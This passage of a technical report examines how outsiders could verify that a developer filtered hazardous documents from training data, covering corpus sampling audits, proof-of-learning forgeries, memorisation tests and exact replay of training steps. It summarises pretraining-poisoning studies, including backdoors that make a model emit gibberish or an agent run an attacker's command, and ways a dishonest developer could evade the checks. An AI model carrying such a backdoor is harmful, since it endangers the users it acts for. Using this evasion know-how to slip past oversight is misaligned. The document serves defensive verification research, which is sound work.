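5. The verifier also runs the filter on each document from the filtered corpus, which should pass, and the developer proves that the same document is in the raw corpus.

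The filtered corpus matters most for safety because the model is supposed to learn from it. The verifier can run the filter on random samples from this corpus to find documents that should have been removed. Tracing the samples back to the raw corpus can expose documents that were added later, including hazardous text that someone reworded to score below the filter's threshold. Tracing works only if the text is unchanged or the verifier can repeat the changes. The developer therefore has to do any cleaning, such as stripping menus from web pages, before committing to the raw corpus, or include it in the declared filter.

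The sample from the raw corpus tests the developer's account of what the filter removed. The word list used by O'Brien and colleagues alone removed 8.42% of the main corpus, so it should remove about 253 of 3,000 random raw documents, give or take 30. If it removed only 50, the verifier would suspect that the developer had already filtered the raw corpus before committing to it, especially if the same list removed 8% of an ordinary web crawl.

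A raw corpus collected by someone other than the developer would remove much of that doubt. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would scrape the web and license the data to developers. The trust's main purpose would be to share the revenue from AI with the public whose work went into the data, but it could also publish the root of the raw corpus and check any document against its own copy.

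Berghoff warns that a developer who knows in advance which parts the verifier will check can cheat everywhere else at no risk. The Merkle root itself is not a safe random seed, even though nobody can predict a hash, because the developer chooses the salts and can keep changing them until the root selects favorable positions. Each attempt requires changing one salt and recomputing 30 hashes. If a dishonest corpus has a 5% chance of passing, the developer would need about 20 attempts on average to find a root that passes. The randomness therefore has to come after the commitment, for example from the numbers in a public lottery drawn the following week. Two states that distrust each other's lotteries could each commit to a secret number, reveal both, and use the sum as the seed.

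The agreement needs to state from the start that the verifier will count a chosen document as a violation if the developer says that it has lost the document or that a licence forbids showing it. Otherwise, the developer could avoid showing any document by making one of these claims. The agreement also needs to set a small margin around the classifier's threshold, because the same document can score very slightly differently on different processors.

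### How many documents to check

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the filtered corpus consists of documents that should not be there. One random document is clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance, $(1-p)^n$ has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \le \ln 0.05$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is very nearly $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the condition becomes

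$$n \ge \frac{3}{p}, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \frac{3}{n}$$

If the verifier checks $n$ documents and finds no violations, the violation rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. A clean sample of 3,000 documents puts the rate below 0.1% at the same confidence, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a trillion.

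That is enough to catch many careless mistakes. If the forty files that the crashed job copied across unscored were part of a total of 4,000, about 1% of the main corpus skipped the filter. The filter should have removed 8.42% of those documents. The documents it should have removed make up about 0.09% of the corpus left after filtering, and a random sample of 3,000 documents would catch at least one of them about 94% of the time.

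It is not good enough to catch careful cheating. In a corpus of a billion documents, 0.1% is a million documents. Smaller numbers require much larger samples:

| Violations hidden in a billion documents | Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 250 | 12 million |

With a sample of 3,000, the chance of catching any of the 250 hidden documents is less than one in a thousand. Catching one of $k$ hidden documents requires checking about $3/k$ of the corpus, which is 1.2% for 250 documents, however big the corpus is.

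To catch the developer imagined earlier, who restored 4,400 documents to the annealing data, the sample would have to contain about 58,000 documents. That is manageable, whereas the membership tests had almost no chance of detecting the same 4,400.

Computing power is not really the obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole filter in about 2,900 processor-hours, so at the same average speed 58,000 documents would take one processor about 20 minutes, and 12 million would take it about three days. A verifier allowed to work inside the developer's own data centre could simply run the filter on everything, and would then find all 250. The reason to sample is that the developer doesn't want to show outsiders the data. (A zero-knowledge proof can carry out sample checks without revealing the documents.)

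Some of the sample has to be drawn uniformly from the whole corpus, because a verifier who concentrates on suspicious documents, such as those from biology journals, is relying on labels supplied by the developer. A developer hiding a virology paper can label it as a recipe. Berghoff considers a similar way of targeting random checks of training steps, and finds that an attacker could smooth away whatever signs the verifier was looking for.

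The formula also gives every document equal weight. A developer could join ten thousand papers into one "document", which the audit would be no more likely to sample than a one-page document. Anthropic notes that an attacker who can get one poisoned web page into a corpus could similarly just make the page longer. The audit should either cap the length of a document or draw random tokens and open whichever documents contain them. To draw random tokens, the tree has to record how many tokens each document holds.

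### Would 250 documents matter?

In a language model's training data, 250 poisoned documents are enough to create one kind of backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

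The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Souly and colleagues then tested a second backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from English to German, and again the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data.

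If the number of documents needed for an attack stays at 250 as corpora grow, sampling becomes more work for the verifier, who must still check 1.2% of a larger corpus.

However, 250 documents are not always enough to change a model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant something more complicated, a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of test prompts. Using 200 times as much poisoned data raised this to 20%. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again seems to matter more than their share of the data, but *SilentCall* (2026) reports that models never learned a hidden tool-call backdoor from fewer than 750 examples. Shifting a model's opinions may work differently.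 In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), raising the poisoned share of the data from 0.001% to 0.1% increased the shift in the smallest model's preferences from 3 percentage points to nearly 19.

Learning facts also seems to be more gradual than learning a simple backdoor. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as the name of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and added differently worded documents about them to training data. Models trained without these documents answered questions about the facts at chance level, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents per fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) similarly found that how often a real fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether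 the model can recall it.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a backdoor is a single rule attached to a phrase that appears nowhere else, so clean documents do little to teach or counteract it. Hazardous biology consists of many separate facts. If a developer put back 250 papers on 250 different topics, each important detail might appear only once or twice in the training data.

But this reasoning doesn't show that 250 hazardous documents are safe. They could all describe the same procedure, which would give the model 250 exposures to it. The filtered corpus also still contains plenty of ordinary biology, so a model might need only a little of the removed information to learn something dangerous. Souly and colleagues tested backdoors and did not measure the learning of dangerous knowledge, so a verifier cannot use their result to determine how many restored papers would be harmful.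 Their result is still a reason not to dismiss a small number of documents just because they are a tiny share of the corpus.

### From the corpus to the weights

Even a perfect audit of the corpus cannot establish the third link, between the committed documents and the model's weights. A developer could commit to a properly filtered corpus, open every randomly selected document, and train the model on something else. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* acknowledges that its proofs of presence and absence are meaningful only if the commitment matches the data actually used. Establishing that match requires a further proof of training or secure hardware.

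Having an outside trust collect the raw corpus wouldn't solve this either. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer could train on a private web scrape before training on the trust's data, so the trust would need a separate way to verify that no other dataset was used.

The seed that Choi and colleagues derive from the corpus narrows the gap by fixing the order in which training must go through the declared documents. But a developer could follow that order and still insert extra batches between the declared ones. The documents in those batches would appear in neither tree, so no sample of the committed documents would include them.

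## Can saved checkpoints show which data a model was trained on?

Developers save checkpoints during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. If a developer gives a verifier these checkpoints and the documents it says it used between each one and the next, the verifier can test whether those documents account for how the weights changed. The result is evidence about the third link, that training used only the filtered corpus.

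### Proof-of-learning

The method began as a way to settle who owns a model. Suppose a thief copies a company's weights and claims to have trained them. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Proof-of-Learning* that the company can keep a record of how the weights were produced, which the thief would not have. A similar record would help a company that rents computers for training check that their owners did the work.

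To make the record, the developer saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also logs which documents it used at each step, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. If training began from random weights, the verifier uses a statistical test to check whether they look random. If it began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

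The verifier then loads a checkpoint, repeats the next $k$ steps on the listed documents, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. (A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so two sets of weights can be treated as points with a distance between them.) The verifier accepts the segment if the distance is below a threshold. The threshold can't be zero, because processors add numbers in varying orders, which changes how the results are rounded.

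Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Jia and colleagues had the verifier repeat only a few segments from each pass through the data. They chose the segments in which the weights changed most, because they expected that a forger would have to make some large jumps. The developer's main burden is storing the checkpoints. A thousand checkpoints of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

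### Cheap forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presented false logs for image classifiers that passed the check and took a small fraction of the computing needed for honest training. Jia and colleagues, all seven of whom worked on the 2022 paper, had argued a year earlier that forging such a log would take at least as much computing as honest training. Earlier forgeries had worked only when the check had convenient settings, but these worked across settings. Some exploited slack in the threshold, and others exploited the predictable way the verifier chose segments.

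Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) that nobody had yet fixed the weakness in checks based on retraining. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making such checks withstand attack as an unsolved problem, and *SciCheck* (2026) still cites forgeries that take little computation as a known flaw.

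Fang and colleagues also explained why a patch would be hard to prove secure. They found three gaps.

A tightest possible threshold provably exists for any share of honest steps that the verifier wants to accept. But finding it requires an accurate model of the noise, and nobody has one. The noise varies with the processor, the software and the stage of training.

Checking only part of the log creates another gap. A verifier who repeats a few steps can vouch for the rest only if those few are what Fang and colleagues call a representative subset, meaning that a false step anywhere in the log guarantees a false step in the subset. Nobody knows how to choose one. (Choosing at random gives the verifier some chance of catching a false step, as in the corpus audit, but no guarantee.)

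The last gap is that someone who already has the final weights might be able to find a genuine training path to them with less computation than normal training takes. This is possible for very simple models, because every run ends at the same weights. Neural network runs end at different weights. When Fang and colleagues trained the same small image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random choices, the finished models were on average 71 units apart, while the weights themselves were only about 55 units from zero. An honest run therefore won't reach someone else's weights by chance. Whether a better algorithm could reach them with little computation is an open question in learning theory. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of the scheme without a better understanding of how training works, and they suggested commitments, including a commitment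 to the dataset, as a way forward.

A developer who lied about filtering would be harder to catch than someone who stole the model, because the developer did train it and has the true training log to work from.

### Proving data instead of work

Choi and colleagues adapted the method to this stronger opponent. In their protocol, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, settings, code and checkpoints. They divide checking the transcript into two requirements.

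*Faithfulness* means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from training on the declared data. *Uniqueness* means that the developer cannot find a second dataset on which honest training would have produced the same final weights. Without uniqueness, even a faithful transcript can be worthless. For example, a developer could declare the finished model's weights to be the "random" starting point and report almost no further training. Every reported step would pass verification, but the transcript would omit the documents used to train the model. The protocol therefore has to restrict which training runs count as acceptable.

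For faithfulness, the most direct check is still to retrain a segment. Choi and colleagues measure the error relative to how far the weights moved. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are consecutive checkpoints and $\hat{W}_i$ is where the verifier's own retraining ends up, the error is

$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

Suppose the weights moved 10 units during the segment, both in the transcript and in the retraining, and the two endpoints are 0.2 units apart. The error is then 0.2/10, or 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a limit $\epsilon$, chosen so that an honest repeat would nearly always pass. Dividing by the distance moved prevents one easy trick, where a forger reports movements so small that any error looks negligible.

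Retraining takes so much compute that the verifier can do it for only a few segments. Choi and colleagues wanted a check that used little enough compute to run on all of them.

### Memorisation between checkpoints

They found it in a short-lived form of overfitting. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document better than comparable text it has not seen, and the advantage then fades. To measure it for a document $d$ and checkpoint $W$, the verifier subtracts the loss on $d$ from the average loss on a held-out set:

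$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average held-out loss} - \text{loss on } d$$

The change from one checkpoint to the next is more telling:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.20 before a segment and 3.19 after it, while the loss on one of the segment's documents falls from 3.15 to 3.04. Memorisation of that document rises from 0.05 to 0.15, a change of 0.10. Measuring each document against its own earlier value makes it possible to compare documents of different difficulty.

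This is membership inference under much better conditions than an outsider has with the finished model. The verifier can measure memorisation of each document soon after the model trained on it, and only has to judge the segment as a whole, so it can combine weak signals from many documents. In an honest transcript, memorisation of a segment's documents peaks on average at the next checkpoint, and this peak is missing if the developer invented the checkpoint.

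A variant of the test estimates what share of the declared documents the developer skipped. The verifier ranks the held-out documents by $\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}$ and finds the cut-off for the lowest tenth. Few of the documents that the model has just trained on should fall below it, perhaps 1%. But about 10% of skipped documents will, because the model hasn't trained on them either. If the developer skipped half the segment, about 5.5% of the declared documents will fall below the cut-off. Dividing this by the 10% for held-out documents gives 0.55, which is an upper estimate of the share skipped.

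### A seed made from the data

Memorisation tests address faithfulness. For uniqueness, Choi and colleagues rely on the dataset-derived seed from the previous section. If $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the documents, $H$ is a hash function and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, the seed is

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, r\big)$$

The number $r$ lets a developer run several experiments on one corpus. The seed sets the starting weights, so a developer cannot present a finished model as a random initialization. Fixing the document order also blocks a subtler forgery.

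A forger can try to craft or rearrange training documents so that each step moves the weights in a chosen direction. But a document's effect on the weights depends on what they are when the model trains on it, so to craft a document for step 5,000, the forger has to know the weights at step 4,999. With a dataset-derived seed, the forger learns the starting weights and the document order only after settling every document. Altering one document to improve step 5,000 then changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and moves the altered document to a different place in the order. Trying new values of $r$ doesn't help much, because there are only about four billion of them, while just 20 documents can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways.

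The verifier also has to confirm that training followed the declared order, and can use the memorisation measure for this too. For each document sampled from a segment, the verifier checks whether $\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}$ is above the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order were fictitious, each document would have an even chance of being above the median, and the probability of 70 or more out of 100 being above it would be about 1 in 25,000. This test shows only that documents belonged to the right segment, so the developer must save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

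The seed also determines the held-out set, which consists of the last documents in the shuffled order and is not used for training. This gives the verifier a comparison set drawn at random from the same source as the training data, which outsiders testing a finished model rarely have.

None of this is a proof. Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that nobody could find a random seed for which honest training ends near weights chosen in advance. The argument depends on an assumption about neural networks that they leave for others to establish. They also note that someone might one day devise documents that push the weights the same way in almost any training run, though no known method does this.

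Later work supports the idea that training order has a lasting effect on larger models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The models tended to predict documents from late in the original run better than early ones. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of showing so strong a pattern. The test identifies which run a model came from, but can't show whether that run included other documents.

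### Tests on false transcripts

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on web text for 18,000 steps, or about 8.8 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also studied published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

The new tests added 1.3% to the compute used for training. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on four samples, each equal to 1% of the segment's data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step, so the total is $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$. That figure excludes retraining, and repeating one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add more than 5%.

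They then built several kinds of false transcript. In the first, they spliced two runs together after the ninth checkpoint, which would let a developer hide whatever the second run had learned before the splice. The weights jumped at the splice, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the documents from before it, so the verifier could find the splice without retraining anything.

A forger can disguise the jump by inventing a series of checkpoints along the straight line between the two runs. Choi and colleagues placed these so that the held-out loss fell as smoothly as in a real run. But the invented checkpoints lacked the usual peaks in memorisation, because they had not been trained on the declared documents. A 1% sample was enough to reveal that the peaks were missing. The forger could briefly train each invented checkpoint on the right documents, but this would move the weights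 further and might show up as a new jump.

Next they skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the documents in a segment while declaring all of them. The upper estimate of the share skipped was low for honest segments and clearly higher even when only 5% were skipped. It was too loose to be useful for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but worked for the larger ones. With the 1-billion-parameter model and checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, it was about 5% for an honest run, so the verifier could not rule out that a developer had skipped a few per cent of the declared documents.

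### Added data

For a filtering claim, the most important kind of false transcript is one that omits documents, where the developer trained on everything it declared but also on other data.

The memorisation test cannot detect undeclared training data. It measures how well the model has memorised the documents in the transcript, and the model has memorised those. The verifier has no copy of the undeclared documents, so it can't test whether the model memorised them too. Choi and colleagues confirmed this by adding material to a single GPT-2 segment, either the first, the tenth or the last. They added 50% more web text in one version and 5% of computer code from GitHub in another. With a 1% sample, the memorisation results looked the same as for an honest run.

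Other checks did catch these additions. The weights moved noticeably further in the altered segment than in its neighbours. When the verifier retrained that segment on the declared documents alone, the result was further from the reported checkpoint than any honest repeat was. Retraining also exposed an addition of 1/32 to the data in a segment of the smallest Pythia run.

A verifier can retrain a few segments chosen at random to catch a developer who adds documents throughout training, and can catch a large addition to one segment from the unusual movement of the weights. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape all their tests. They say this is why the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

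Hazardous documents fit that description well. A GPT-2 segment in these experiments contained about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition was nearly 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor would make up less than 0.1% of one segment. The developer in the earlier example restores 4,400 removed papers. If those papers averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would add 8.8 million tokens, which is less than 2% of one segment.

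Random retraining offers little protection against such a developer. If a long run has 1,000 segments and the developer adds documents to three of them, a verifier who retrains ten at random has about a 3% chance of picking any of the three. The developer can also leave out as many declared documents as it adds, so the weights move about as far as they should. Choi and colleagues described this combination but did not test it. The estimate of skipped documents would probably miss a swap of 1 or 2%.

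A verifier with access to the raw corpus could run the memorisation test on the documents that the filter removed, instead of the declared ones, and look for a sudden rise in memorisation at any checkpoint. Choi and colleagues list detecting a particular document as a possible goal but did not test this, and nobody seems to have measured how well it would work on a safety filter. It should be more sensitive than testing the finished model, since memorisation is strongest soon after training on a document. However, it would not detect a purchased journal archive that was never in the raw corpus, and it might miss a rewritten paper that kept too little of the original wording. Detecting documents the verifier doesn't already have requires accounting for every training step, which is the purpose of detailed logs and exact replay.

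### Swapped documents and small changes

Since at least 2022, researchers have studied whether a developer could swap documents in a transcript without the verifier noticing. To hide a document, the developer would replace the batch containing it with another batch that would have changed the weights in almost the same way.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors from early attacks of this kind with the noise in honest repeats. When the forger replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the noise at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times the noise with bfloat16, a coarser number format that many developers of large models use. A verifier with a well-chosen threshold would catch all of these forgeries. But when the forger replaced only one example in a batch of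 100 and training used bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise.

That is the relevant case for hazardous documents, because one paper has little influence on the average of a large batch. The dataset-derived seed stops a developer from making the swap after training, since changing a document would change the whole order. But a developer could still plan ahead, declaring a harmless document and training on a hazardous one in its place. A developer who did this could not search for a substitute with a closely matching effect, but might not need one if the batch were large enough.

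Suliman and colleagues also found that a good threshold is hard to choose. With deterministic settings, repeating a run on the same type of processor gave no error, but repeating it on a different type gave an error about 100 times the noise the verifier would normally see on its own machine. A strict verifier might therefore reject an honest developer who had used different hardware. All these results come from small models, the largest with under 6 million parameters.

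*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that the set of data points that imitate a given training update shrinks rapidly as the required accuracy rises. A forger would almost never find such a point by drawing ordinary data at random and would have to construct something atypical, which a statistical test might expose. The proofs cover simple models and, under further assumptions, smooth ones. They treat data as points in continuous space, so it is unclear how much of the result applies to text. The result also gives less assurance against a planned swap that relies on a large batch to hide the difference, because that swap would not need an accurate imitation.

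In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the checks against an attacker who knows how they work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and added to each honest update a small push towards a wrong answer on one of 100 examples. They chose examples on which the model had been nearly undecided, because these were easy targets. They then made the push as strong as each check would allow.

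| Check | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Memorisation test | 86% |
| Distance between weights, every step | 0% |
| Distance between weights, every 400 steps | 31% |
| Distance between weights, every 2,000 steps | 100% |

The memorisation test made no difference, but Su and colleagues tested it alone and over ten-step segments, so the result does not show that the full protocol of Choi and colleagues would have failed. The distance figures are more worrying, because retraining is supposed to catch what the memorisation test misses. Choi and colleagues saved checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Noise builds up over longer segments, so the threshold has to rise, which gives an attacker more room to cheat.

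Su and colleagues propose comparing gradients instead of weights. A gradient is the direction and size of the change to each parameter computed from a batch, before the optimiser limits or rescales it. They measured how much gradients differ when the same training is honestly repeated on various processors, and rejected any gradient that differed by more than that. No attack succeeded against this check, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Rechecking 5% of a run added 14.3% to the computation in a test that trained about 25 million of the model's parameters. The method does not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored values, and nobody has shown that it works for pretraining a large model.

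### Access, hardware and later training

The protocol of Choi and colleagues gives the verifier access to the training data, weights and code, which few frontier developers would hand over. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so that the developer shares only hashes beforehand.

The verifier also needs processors that can reproduce a segment of the original run, and it might not be able to afford them for the largest models. Under one proposal, the developer would retrain the chosen segment itself and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments, and they would repeat the process until the segment was small enough for the verifier to check.

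The memorisation signal can also fade towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. It nearly disappeared in the smallest Pythia model but remained clear in the 1-billion-parameter model. Developers often add their best material, including scientific papers, at this stage, so a verifier would want to know how strong the signal is there before relying on it. A developer might also weaken the evidence on purpose by secretly using a lower learning rate than it reports, so that an altered segment changes the weights less. Choi and colleagues leave open whether a developer could do this without harming the model.

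Finally, the seed requires the data to exist before training begins. A developer who receives data in large instalments can compute a new seed for each one, but this does not work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from text it produces during training. Choi and colleagues exclude such training from their protocol. Most current frontier models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so their developers could use these checks on the pretraining run but would need other evidence about what the model learned afterwards.

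## Can replaying a few training steps rule out undeclared data?

Checkpoints saved a thousand steps apart leave most of a training run unrecorded. A developer could instead log every step, and a verifier could have a few randomly chosen steps recomputed. Each step takes the current weights, the optimiser's stored values and a batch of documents, and produces new weights. If the recomputed weights differ from the logged ones, the developer did something other than what the log describes.

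When the comparison is exact, even one added document causes a mismatch. That would remove the tolerance that a forger can exploit in a checkpoint audit. But training is not exactly repeatable by default.

### Why honest runs drift apart

Computers store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in 32-bit arithmetic, which holds about seven digits:

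$$(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 10^{-6} = 10^{-6}$$

In the first sum, the small number disappears when the computer rounds the result of the addition.

An AI processor splits a large sum among hundreds of units and, by default, adds their results in whatever order they finish, which changes from run to run. When Qiang and colleagues repeated one gradient calculation ten times, the largest difference in any single value averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these differences can build up.

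Switching to another type of processor can also change the results, because it has a different number of units and divides the sums differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia processor, using the same software and random seed, with deterministic settings switched on. As Suliman and colleagues also found, runs on the same type matched exactly, but runs on different types diverged.

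### Making replay exact

On a single type of processor, the remedy is to fix the order of the additions. This slows the computation, mainly because some units have to wait their turn. The slowdown is worst in the gradient calculation for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to each other. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic setting of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention, cut the speed of that calculation by up to 37.9%. By rearranging the work, they made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a newer program that brings a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter model within 0.5% of the usual speed.

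Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes deterministic training calculations with "minimal performance overhead", which the developer uses to trace faults. A frontier developer may therefore already have the repeatable training that a verifier would ask for.

A verifier whose processors differ from the developer's needs more help from the developer. Srivastava and colleagues have both sides calculate in higher precision than the model needs and round the result after every layer. This usually erases the differences between their results, but if one processor gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a halfway point, and the verifier rounds them the same way. With this log, all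 three types of processor produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million.

Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The size of the log is a bigger problem. The log for a GPT-2 step of only 512 tokens took up about 20 megabytes, and at that rate a step of 4 million tokens would need more than 100 gigabytes. The auditor used only about 20 of the logged entries per step, but Srivastava and colleagues had no reliable way to predict which ones. A dishonest developer could also log false roundings to steer the result. The researchers think this gives little room for cheating, since every model the developer could produce this way would still come from the declared data.

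*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the log by using a software library that does every sum in the same order on every type of processor. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with it took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374% longer on the smaller T4. The library works only in 32-bit precision and on one processor at a time, but developers train large models in lower precision on thousands of processors.

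A verifier could also accept small mismatches, as Su and colleagues do by setting a limit on gradient differences. They estimate that this adds about a fifth as much computation as an exact-replay scheme does. However, any deviation within the limit passes.

### Settling a dispute between two trainers

When two parties report different training results, exact replay can also show which one is wrong, using little computation. In Verde, a client gives the same training job to two companies, and each returns a hash of its final result. If the hashes match, the client accepts the model. If they don't, a referee searches for the point where the runs diverged.

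Each company sends hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints, and the referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. The companies rerun the training just before that checkpoint and send more closely spaced hashes, repeating this until a single step remains. They then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication, and the referee recomputes the first operation on which they disagree. The reruns add less than 6% to each company's work, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

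If at least one company is honest, the client gets the correct model, and a single undeclared document anywhere in the run is enough to start a dispute. But the second company needs the whole filtered corpus and has to repeat the entire training run, an expense that Choi and colleagues ruled out for routine checks. If both companies cheat in the same way, their results match, so no dispute reaches the referee.

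The search for the first disputed operation may be more useful for the narrower task of settling disagreements over a single replayed step. If a verifier replays a step and gets a different result from the developer, each could accuse the other of lying. A court or a third country could settle the matter by recomputing only the first disputed operation, without receiving the whole model.

### Training Witnesses

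Liu and Sharma avoid most of the hardware problem by replaying steps on the developer's machines shortly after the original calculation. The verifier receives only the resulting log and can check it in one pass on an ordinary processor core.

The log begins with a random number for that run and commitments to the starting weights and the training code. The verifier allows one attempt per number and treats an abandoned run as a failure, so that a developer can't keep restarting until the random checks miss the bad steps. A measuring program then does the following for each training step.

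1. It records a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimiser's stored values and hashes of the batch.
2. After the developer's machine has carried out the step, it records a fingerprint and hash of the results.
3. It computes a random-looking number from these records and the ones before them. With a set probability, which was 1% in the main experiments, the number selects the step for replay.
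4. If so, it reruns the declared training code on the same inputs. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, all of the optimiser's values and one randomly chosen weight with the original results.
5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous record, using a new key each time.

The developer has to commit to the result of a step before finding out whether the program will replay it. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can later change or remove a record without breaking the chain of hashes.

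The fingerprint at the start of each step must also match the one at the end of the previous step, so a developer can't insert extra batches between the declared ones. The developer would have to hide them inside a logged step, and replaying that step would expose them.

A developer could also hide data in the training code. If the code contained a library of virology papers, it could train the model on them regardless of what was in the logged batch. The system therefore extracts a self-contained copy of the code, measures its size and commits to it. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier can inspect the starting weights for anything hidden there. For a model trained from scratch, the verifier could instead recompute those weights using Choi and colleagues' dataset-derived seed.

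The log records each batch as training uses it, so the method could in principle cover reinforcement learning, where a seed cannot be derived from the data. The method would not show where the text in those batches came from, and Liu and Sharma tested it only on pretraining.

### The fingerprint

Copying and hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program shrinks them first. It multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ that has far fewer columns, and hashes the product $\theta Q$. A change $\delta$ to one row of the weights leaves the fingerprint untouched only if

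$$\delta Q = 0$$

Liu and Sharma prove that if $Q$ has $l$ columns, any change that leaves a row's fingerprint the same must alter at least $l+1$ weights in that row. For example, if a row has 2,048 weights and $Q$ has 20 columns, altering 20 or fewer weights always changes the fingerprint. A carefully chosen change to 21 weights can leave it the same, and can then be detected only by the replay's comparison of one random weight.

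The proven guarantee is therefore weak in the worst case. If a developer altered only 21 of 2 billion weights in this way, a replay would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of comparing any of them. Ordinary training on a hidden document is much easier to catch, because it changes weights throughout the model and isn't designed to preserve the fingerprint.

To see whether a forger could do better, Liu and Sharma took an honestly trained model with 100 million parameters and altered it to behave differently on chosen text while keeping its fingerprint close to the original. In one version, they allowed only changes in directions that should not affect the fingerprint. Their check still detected all the altered models they reported. The closer they kept the fingerprint to the original, the harder it was to change the model's behaviour on the chosen text without damaging it on ordinary text.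 This is encouraging, but the model was small and a better attack might exist.

### Searching the log for a document

The program hashes each batch in two ways. A cryptographic hash ties the batch to its record. A faster "rolling" hash covers every fixed-length sequence of tokens. A verifier who has a copy of a passage can therefore search the log for it, but the search won't find paraphrases.

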